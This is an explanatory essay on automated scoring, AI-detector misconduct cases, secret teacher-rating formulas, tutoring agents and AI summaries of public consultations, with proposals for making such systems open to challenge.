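American pupils write essays in state tests, and a person can reread them. In Texas, software has scored most of the longer written answers on the state's STAAR tests since December 2023. The Texas Education Agency says an "automated scoring engine" scores the answers first, then at least 25% go to human scorers, whose scores the agency uses to monitor the engine. The answers sent to people include those the engine scored with low confidence and unusual ones with slang or words in another language, according to an article relayed by Downes. In New Jersey, machines alone scored about 90% of essays last year, a state spokesperson says in the newsletter ClassCloud.

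A Texas family that disagrees with a score can ask for a rescore through the school district. It costs $50, though the state can waive the fee if the score was wrong. State officials told the San Antonio Report that the fee predates automated scoring. Even if it does, a family without $50 to spare has to be confident that the score will change before it asks.

Districts can request rescoring in bulk. In 2025 the Dallas district submitted more than 5,400 written answers, and about 35% received higher scores after a person read them, according to *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, published by the teachers' association ATPE. The year before, about 43% received higher scores. Among the third-grade tests, 85% rose. If the district paid $50 per answer and got refunds for those that rose, it spent about $175,000 in 2025.

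Dallas presumably sent the answers that looked most underrated, so these figures don't show that a third of all scores are too low. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* quotes a different objection from Scott Brister, a Texas appeals judge, who wrote in an opinion that a rescore can show whether a machine and a person agree, but not necessarily which of them is right.

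Brister's point is fair for a single essay, but a random sample of many essays can show more. If the engine and the human scorers differed only by chance, people would raise about as many scores as they lowered. Texas already has human scores for at least a quarter of answers. It could publish, for each grade, how often the engine scored lower than a person, as long as it left out answers sent to people because they were unusual.

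Texas has since made some rescoring automatic. A new law, House Bill 8, requires people to rescore some reading and language arts tests from the 2027–28 school year, and the state started early, in December 2025. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, the state rescores the long written answers of pupils who are one point short of the next level, without their parents having to ask or pay. But a pupil whose essay was scored far too low may be several points short, and would still need someone to notice the error.

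In Massachusetts in 2025, a fault led to wrong scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the state's MCAS tests, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state says this affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, although 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

A teacher in the city of Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July, while districts were checking preliminary results. A district official reread an essay that had scored zero out of seven and gave it a six, according to Briefly's summary of the same article. ClassCloud reports that the official reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found that the AI had taken off points without proper reason, for instance when pupils quoted the passage without quotation marks. The contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays and checked random batches of others.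 The fault was fixed by early August.

An error rate of 0.2% is low, and people may do no better. It is more worrying that a teacher found the fault before the contractor did. Kang writes in *An open letter about AI grading children's essays* that people read only 10% of the essays. If those were chosen at random, they would have included about 140 of the faulty ones, enough to reveal a pattern if someone had compared the human and automated scores. The teacher probably had an advantage because she knew what her pupils could write. States should therefore show schools every essay next to its score while there is still time to object.

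In September 2026, Texas found errors of another kind, in answers where pupils type only a number, a word or a phrase. Its annual review raised scores on about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams, or roughly 27,000, The Texas Tribune reports. Nine schools and five districts received better ratings as a result, according to Texas Public Radio (2026). The essay engine hadn't scored any of these answers, so going back to simpler technology wouldn't end scoring errors. Texas corrected the scores without waiting for a family to pay for a rescore.

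### When an AI detector flags a student

A rescore works because both sides can read the essay. But as with the NeurIPS papers, no one can tell from the text alone whether a student had AI write it.

A degree loses value if students can get one for work they didn't do, and few who cheat will confess if a denial is enough to clear them. Most universities say a flag from an AI detector only gives them a reason to look more closely. The University of Melbourne says a score from Turnitin's detector isn't definitive proof. But a student there told UMSU, the student union, that the only question at a hearing was why the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The student also heard at the hearing that the technology was unreliable, and the university dropped the allegation a week later. A student who wrote her own essay can't explain why it was flagged, because she doesn't know what caused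 the software's mistake.

Better evidence comes from drafts, notes, earlier work and a viva (an interview in which the student explains the essay). In July 2025 the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, published six case summaries that show how using such evidence can go wrong.

In case CS072502, an international student got a mark of zero after failing to show a good understanding of their work in a viva. The student had used the writing program Grammarly and believed this was allowed. The viva took place long after submission, and the student said the delay had affected their memory of the work. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) records that the ombudsman found the complaint justified. A late viva tests a student's memory as well as whether they wrote the work.

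The panel in case CS072504 had a full transcript of the viva and found that the student had used AI without acknowledging it and had colluded with someone else. The OIA partly upheld the complaint. In what seems to be the same case, the student had said they used Google to look up synonyms because English wasn't their first language, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, adds that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

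Universities also win such cases. In CS072503, a student said in the viva that they had used AI to help write a dissertation, but hadn't declared it on the form that asked about it. The OIA rejected the complaint. The viva gave the university evidence that didn't depend on a detector, which is the best argument for holding one. In CS072506, an MBA student used a detector to argue that AI had partly written the feedback on a dissertation. The university replied that its markers used a standard template, and the OIA rejected that complaint too. By the same standard, a detector score alone isn't enough to prove that a student used AI.

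Drafts may not persuade a panel. The OIA notes that one postgraduate (CS072505) supplied earlier versions of an essay and the correct sources for references the university considered invented, but the university still upheld the allegation. Other students never saved drafts, and some of them come under pressure to hand over their search history instead. One student, quoted by Dataconomy, said that people facing the cost of repeating a course do what the university wants. A search history can reveal illness or debt, and it proves little because a student could have used AI on another device.

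Improvement over a student's earlier work is also weak evidence of cheating, because a student who gets good help will write better than before. In a New York case, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University, was in a programme for students with autism and related conditions and had tutoring for his history essay. Turnitin gave the essay a score of 100%. His professor gave him a zero and accused him of using AI, specifically Grammarly, according to LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student* (2026). The essay also seemed "too advanced" for a first-year student, Newsday reports. Newby said that his disabilities and the tutoring had influenced his style.

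On 28 January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber ruled that the university's finding against Newby was "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear his record, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026). Newby had used a New York procedure that lets a court check whether an institution acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge found the allegations "completely false", but that phrase appears to be Newby's own, and the court rejected only the basis for the university's decision.

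Plagiarism Today notes that American courts have usually been reluctant to overturn such findings. This makes some sense, because a history professor can assess a history essay better than a judge can. The argument is weaker when the professor relies on a score from software that neither of them can examine.

The university should therefore have to prove the offence with evidence other than the score. It should hold the viva within a couple of weeks, tell the student beforehand which passages raised suspicion, and let her correct the record of what she said. It should also publish how many students its detector flagged and how many it later cleared. Cambridge's student complaints and discipline office (OSCCA) reports that it grew from 10.1 to 13.6 full-time posts in 2024–25 as cases increased. But the office deals with much more than AI, so we can infer little about detectors from its growth.

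### The Houston teachers' secret scores

Teachers can be on the other side of an automated judgement. From 2011 the Houston school district rated many of them with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model compared how much a teacher's pupils improved on standardised tests with the statewide average. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain it was:

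teacher's index = EVAAS score ÷ standard error of the score

A teacher with an index below −2 was rated "well below" average. Pupils' test results counted for half of a teacher's appraisal in the first years. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Each year from 2011 to 2014, it parted with 20% to 25% of them.

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and wouldn't show it even to the district, which didn't check the scores. An expert for the teachers had far more access than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores. The district also refused to recalculate a single score after finding a mistake, because doing so would have meant paying for a new analysis of every teacher and might have changed other teachers' scores.

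In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test. The laboratory had destroyed their samples, so they couldn't have them retested, and an appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute for a retest. The Houston judge reasoned that the teachers were in the same position, since the district had told them how EVAAS worked in general but hadn't given them enough information to "verify or replicate" their own scores.

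The judge wrote that if a public body makes important employment decisions with a secret formula that denies people due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone. He didn't order SAS to reveal its secrets. This remedy rightly puts the pressure on the district, which, unlike the teacher, can choose another product.

The ruling let the claim go to trial without deciding it. The judge dismissed the teachers' other claims, including that EVAAS was too poor a measure to be rational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The teachers could therefore demand to check the arithmetic but not to be judged by a better measure. They had a claim only because their contracts gave them a protected interest in their jobs, and a pupil with a low test score may have no comparable interest.

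Education Week (2017) reports that the two sides settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers, a union, the settlement ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

An AI agent that rated teachers from lesson recordings would have even more trouble meeting it, because the agent might rate the same lesson differently the second time. The district would need to keep the recording, the instructions, the model version and the agent's notes on each criterion. To check a relative score like Houston's, a teacher would also need other teachers' data, which she shouldn't see. An independent expert could recalculate the scores in confidence and tell her whether hers was right. But the English exam results show that recalculating achieves little when the calculation is correct and the person disagrees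 with the prediction.

### Agents that tutor, place or recommend

A tutoring agent may never issue anything a parent would recognise as a decision. In an invented example, a ten-year-old types "0,5" in a maths program that expects "0.5". The agent marks three answers wrong and moves her to easier exercises. She gets those right, but they don't include the fractions the rest of the class is learning. In January the agent recommends a lower maths group, and the teacher, who sees three months of easy work, agrees. Her parents can object to the group, but by then she is behind the class in fractions.

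The AI Act lists four uses in education as high-risk:

- deciding on access or admission to schools and courses, or assigning people to them
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the result steers how someone learns
- assessing what level of education a person should receive or will be able to get
- monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

The second item on the list covers the tutor in the example, and the third probably covers its recommendation. A program that only answers questions about fractions may fall outside the list. The fourth item may not cover a detector that checks an essay written at home, since the essay may not count as a test. Software that evaluates teachers comes under the Act's separate entry on employment. The duties for all these systems start in December 2027.

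Parents don't have to wait until then to ask questions. The GDPR already lets them request a copy of the personal data that the school holds about their child, which should include any level the agent has assigned to her. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets parents inspect their child's education records, though a school may argue that a vendor's logs aren't part of them. A general request may produce hundreds of pages of exercises, so it helps to ask for specific entries:

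| What to ask for | What it would show in the example |
|---|---|
| The starting level and where it came from | She began at the same level as her class |
| Each change of level, with its date and the answers behind it | Three answers typed with a comma moved her down in October |
| Topics the agent skipped | She never saw the exercises on fractions |
| Recommendations to staff, and what staff did | The teacher accepted the lower group without a separate test |
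| The version of the program and its settings | The program accepted only a decimal point |

The second row matters most because it lets a parent see the comma. A school can get such a record only if the vendor keeps one, so the contract should require it. The school should also tell parents whenever the agent changes a child's level for more than a week or two. Parents could then object in October, before the easier exercises had affected what their child knew.

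The school can give the girl a short test on paper, have a teacher mark it, and place her according to the result, a simple remedy that Ofqual couldn't offer in the summer of 2020. If she has missed three months of fractions, she should get lessons to catch up before the test. The school should also search the agent's records for other pupils who typed a comma.

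## Checking AI summaries of what the public said

When a government consults the public, an AI tool may sort thousands of responses before a minister sees any of them. If an argument gets lost in the sorting, the person who made it receives no decision to appeal. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, a tool for analysing these responses.

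### How 30 responses disappear

According to the official record of Consult, published by Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), a language model labels each answer as for or against the proposal. It then reads the answers in batches, lists the common topics in each batch, merges similar topics and rewords them neutrally. Finally, it rereads the answers and assigns each one the topics that fit. Officials can change the results, and they write the report.

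Suppose the ministry in charge of the invented allowance wants to accept only online applications. It receives 10,000 responses, and 30 respondents say the law entitles people to apply on paper. If they are right, a court could strike down the change.

| Stage | What the software does | What happens to the 30 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing themes | Lists common topics in 100 batches of 100 responses | About 74 batches contain none of them, 22 contain one and four contain two or more, so the point rarely looks common |
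| Merging themes | Combines similar topics | "The law requires paper forms" joins "Availability of paper forms", which 2,400 people raised because they struggle with the internet |
| Assigning responses | Gives each response the themes that fit | All 30 go under "Availability of paper forms" |
| Counting | Ranks the themes | A separate legal theme would have 0.3% of responses and come near the bottom |
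| Drafting | Describes the most common themes | "Many respondents worried about people without internet access" |

The minister reads the summary and promises computers in libraries. Each step is defensible, since the 30 people did want paper forms, and nobody decided to ignore their legal argument. Officials who read a random sample could easily miss that argument too. A sample of 200 responses has a 45% chance of including at least one of the 30, and officials would have to read about 950 to raise that to 95%.

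### What the tests of Consult measured

The Incubator for AI has tested Consult on several live consultations. The tests compare the themes the tool assigned to each answer with those a human reviewer settled on. They use a measure called F1, which combines recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found) with precision (the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted):

F1 = 2 ÷ (1/recall + 1/precision)

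If a reviewer assigns themes A and C to an answer and the tool finds only A, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The evaluators average F1 over all answers.

The first live test used a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as injections, which drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Another used evidence sent to the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, and the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives the results. In the largest test, described in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers about reforms to health and disability benefits.

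| Consultation | F1, Consult against reviewers | F1, reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not tested |
| Water | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The benefits evaluation concludes that Consult's themes matched the reviewers' more closely than the reviewers' matched each other's. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the reviewers saw Consult's themes first and changed only what they disagreed with. When two people edit the same draft in different places, each version usually stays closer to the draft than to the other version. Officials also gave further feedback on the list of themes between the comparison of reviewers and the main test of Consult.

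The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) shows how much it might matter whether people see the AI's output before doing their own analysis. The tool, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute, scored 0.75 against people who had worked without seeing its output and 0.93 against officials who had started from it. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the output first doesn't explain the whole gap, but the lower figure is the safer guide.

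Even a perfectly fair average would barely reflect rare views. Suppose a reviewer gives the 30 responses two themes, "paper forms" and "unlawful", and the tool finds only the first. Each of the 30 then scores 0.67 instead of 1, but the average over all 10,000 responses falls by only 0.001.

The evaluators also checked whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes, which they consider more important for policy than exact counts. Themes in the benefits consultation moved by half a place on average, but the test left out themes found in fewer than 5% of answers. In the Scottish question that Makinson and colleagues chose as an example, Consult counted 318 answers for one theme and 277 for another. The reviewers counted 250 and 329, which reversed the order of the top two themes.

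### The errors reviewers found

The best evidence of how views get lost comes from the Scottish test. Both Consult and the reviewers could mark an answer "Other" if it gave a reason that wasn't on the list. Consult did this 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded people as giving no reason when a reviewer thought they had.

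Some of these corrections were mistakes, because reviewers had overlooked a theme on the list or used "Other" to mark a negative tone. But reviewers later found that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's first, longer list and had dropped out when it was shortened. They concluded that they should have trusted the original list more.

In the benefits test, reviewers marked roughly 3,200 answers (4.5%) "None of the above". The evaluation cites this as a sign that the list was complete enough, which is reasonable for common themes. But 4.5% is 15 times the share of responses that raise the legal defect in the invented consultation, so the list could still miss a point that rare. Consult couldn't choose "None of the above" this time, so it couldn't signal that an answer didn't fit.

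Consult also did poorly at first on answers collected by a campaign website, some of which described how losing a disability benefit would affect people's lives. It scored 0.42 and 0.46 against two sets of reviewers, who scored only 0.48 against each other. In a second round with single reviewers it scored 0.86, an improvement the evaluation doesn't explain. Consult was about as accurate for people who reported a disability as for those who didn't.

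### How much officials checked

The government promised in its press release on Consult that officials will always review the themes and how the tool sorts responses into them. In Scotland, officials checked every answer, taking a median of 23 seconds on each. This is less worrying than the 21 seconds spent on the invented refusal, because many answers were only a sentence or two long and reviewers spent more time on longer ones. But the reviewers said they would rather not check every answer in future.

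For the water review, the government says Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. At 23 seconds per answer, they could check about 3,400 answers in that time, so they probably didn't check most of the sorting.

How a response was read also depended on who sent it. Of the 50,114 responses to the Independent Water Commission (2025), 1,769 came directly and the rest came through campaigns. Policy experts individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and other organisations sent outside the questionnaire. A company lawyer who spotted a legal defect would have had an expert reader, while a member of the public who made the same point in the questionnaire would have depended on Consult and whoever checked its output. For one question with 361 written answers, the published summary lists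 the top five themes, the last of which appeared in 9% of answers, so a point made by 30 people (8%) would have been left out.

The Department for Transport's tool keeps a separate list of rare themes, called "golden insights". This is a sensible answer to the problem, but nobody yet knows how well it works. Without human help, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes that researchers had identified, but this test covered only main themes. The tool also found 90% of the rare themes on officials' final lists, but officials had made those lists by editing the tool's own, so the figure doesn't account for rare themes that both missed. The department requires a review of the themes, but a formal check of how the tool assigned responses to them is optional.

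### The duty to answer in US rulemaking

In the United States, 30 comments can determine whether a regulation survives. An agency that proposes a rule must usually invite public comments, and the Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that the agency must consider and respond to the significant ones. Significance depends on what a comment says, so one comment with a good legal argument can matter more than a petition with a million signatures.

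In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put an air pollution rule on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to address one point, whether the rule still made sense if some states dropped out of it. The dissenting justices doubted that anyone had raised this point clearly enough. An agency that relied on a ranking of themes could break its duty in the same way without knowing that such a comment existed.

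Agencies have good reason to want help with public comments. Caputo cites a 2024 revision of the limit for fine particles in the air, which changed one number but took three years and involved 700,000 comments. He suggests that agencies could use AI to process comments while courts and the public use it to test the agencies' reasoning. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, though that total covers every kind of task.

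For years, agencies have used simpler software to group near-identical comments from mass campaigns, which saves a lot of pointless reading. But if someone adds a paragraph about an unlawful provision to a campaign's standard letter, the software may group her comment with thousands of others. Officials should therefore see whatever differs from the standard text.

Agencies have also begun to use AI to help write the rules. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the housing department had used an AI tool to review more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, and that an employee said the tool had made several errors. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. If one model drafts a rule and also sorts the objections to it, the model may overlook an objection to a mistake for the same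 reason that it made the mistake. A description of the system, such as the dossier Caputo proposes, would help a court understand how the model missed the objection, but the agency would still have to answer the commenter.

### When AI looks for common ground

AI can also take part while people are still forming their views. The best-known experiment used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. One model drafted several statements for the group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and showed the group the top statements. Members then criticised the leading statement, and the system revised it.

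The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Groups preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and outside judges rated the AI's statements clearer and fairer. The mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system could replace a trained mediator. Group members' views often moved closer together, and the revised statements gave weight to dissenters' criticisms. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the population.

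Participants saw the statement and could object to it before it was final, so they had more control than people who respond to a consultation. The main objection is that they never spoke to each other. Habermas thought people should persuade each other with reasons, but these participants exchanged text with a machine that searched for wording most of them would accept. The system also doesn't check facts. If four members of a group want online applications only and the fifth knows that this is illegal, a statement about "making online applications easy for everyone" might please all five without mentioning that online-only applications are illegal.

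Newer commercial tools leave the conversation to people. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, which transcribes small-group discussions recorded on participants' phones and analyses them while everyone is still in the room. Participants can challenge the AI's interpretation. A person who raised a legal problem could notice at once that the analysis had left it out, and could get it added if the organisers leave time for corrections and she is willing to speak up.

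### Making a summary open to challenge

According to DSIT's record, Consult has no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions. People who want to complain about how a department handled their response have to use that department's own procedure, but they can hardly complain about a classification they have never seen.

Every theme must first link to its responses, and every response to its themes. Consult's dashboard already lets officials read the original answers. If the ministry published those answers, with names removed and the contributors' permission, a legal charity could open the theme "Availability of paper forms" and find its 30 responses. After the water review, a minister said it was up to the commission whether to publish the submissions (Parallel Parliament, *Independent Water Commission*, 2025).

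Contributors should also be able to correct how the tool classified their responses. The ministry could send each of them a short message: "We filed your response under 'Availability of paper forms'. Did we miss anything?" If 3% of the 10,000 replied and each reply took four minutes to read, the work would take 20 hours. People who had taken the trouble to look up the law would probably reply. To stop campaigns from using corrections to inflate their numbers, the ministry could reread a corrected response without counting it again.

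The third safeguard is a second summary made by a different method, because running the same count with another model might bury the same point again. A better method is to have a model read each response separately and flag any claim that the proposal is unlawful, unworkable or based on a factual mistake, however few people make it. If the model found 27 of the 30 and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, officials would have about 127 responses to read, roughly a day's work. They could then pass the legal argument to a lawyer.

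Outsiders can make a second summary too, if they have the documents. Canada's government used four companies' language models to analyse 64,600 public responses about its AI strategy, and also had AI summarise 32 papers from an expert group. The government published the papers, and for *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) had ChatGPT and Perplexity summarise them again. He found that the official summary had softened the experts' disagreements and their criticism of the government's slowness. He couldn't repeat this for the public's responses because the government hadn't posted them.

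Geist had asked specifically for areas of disagreement, so his instructions may explain some of the difference. This is why governments should publish their own instructions. Canada's innovation ministry claimed a success rate of at least 90% in categorising responses, but BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* notes that the ministry disclosed neither its prompts nor how it defined success. The ministry also reported that respondents "strongly emphasized" certain points, but did not say how many had done so. Britain does better here, since the Incubator for AI publishes Consult's code. A department should also publish the background information it gave the tool and every version of the list of themes, so that people can see when a theme was removed and who removed it.

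### Whether human summaries were any better

Officials could fairly reply that human summaries were hard to trace too, since few people who answered a consultation ten years ago could find out which theme an official had put their answer under. In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers agreed on the themes only 62% of the time and made procedural errors, such as skipping part of a response, in 29 of 1,200 answers. The Department for Transport's guidance recommends that people draw up their list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. In the invented consultation, a sample of 100 would have only a 26% chance of including the legal argument.

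People also overlook rare views when they rank themes by how common they are. One manual analysis by the Scottish Government presents the three most common themes for each question in full and summarises some of the others. The Scottish Government's *Water services* has a better rule and gives a view held by very few people no less weight than a common one. AI could follow either rule, so a government's choice of rule may matter more than whether people or software sort the responses.

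But the reply leaves out what people can notice when they read every response. If six officials divided the 10,000 between them, each would see about five of the 30. Any of them might wonder whether what they had read was true and ask a lawyer, even if the form had no box for it. The current tools remove most of that reading, so officials are less likely to notice something nobody had asked about.

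They also make it affordable to run checks that used to cost too much. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. Once software has assigned themes to responses, linking the two costs almost nothing, and a day spent reading flagged legal objections would use little of the saving.

The checks will matter more as people use AI to write their responses. In *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, points out that a tool for objecting to British planning applications already exists. He suggests limiting each citizen to one submission. This would make the counts harder to inflate, but a ministry would still have to look for the 30 people who had read the law.
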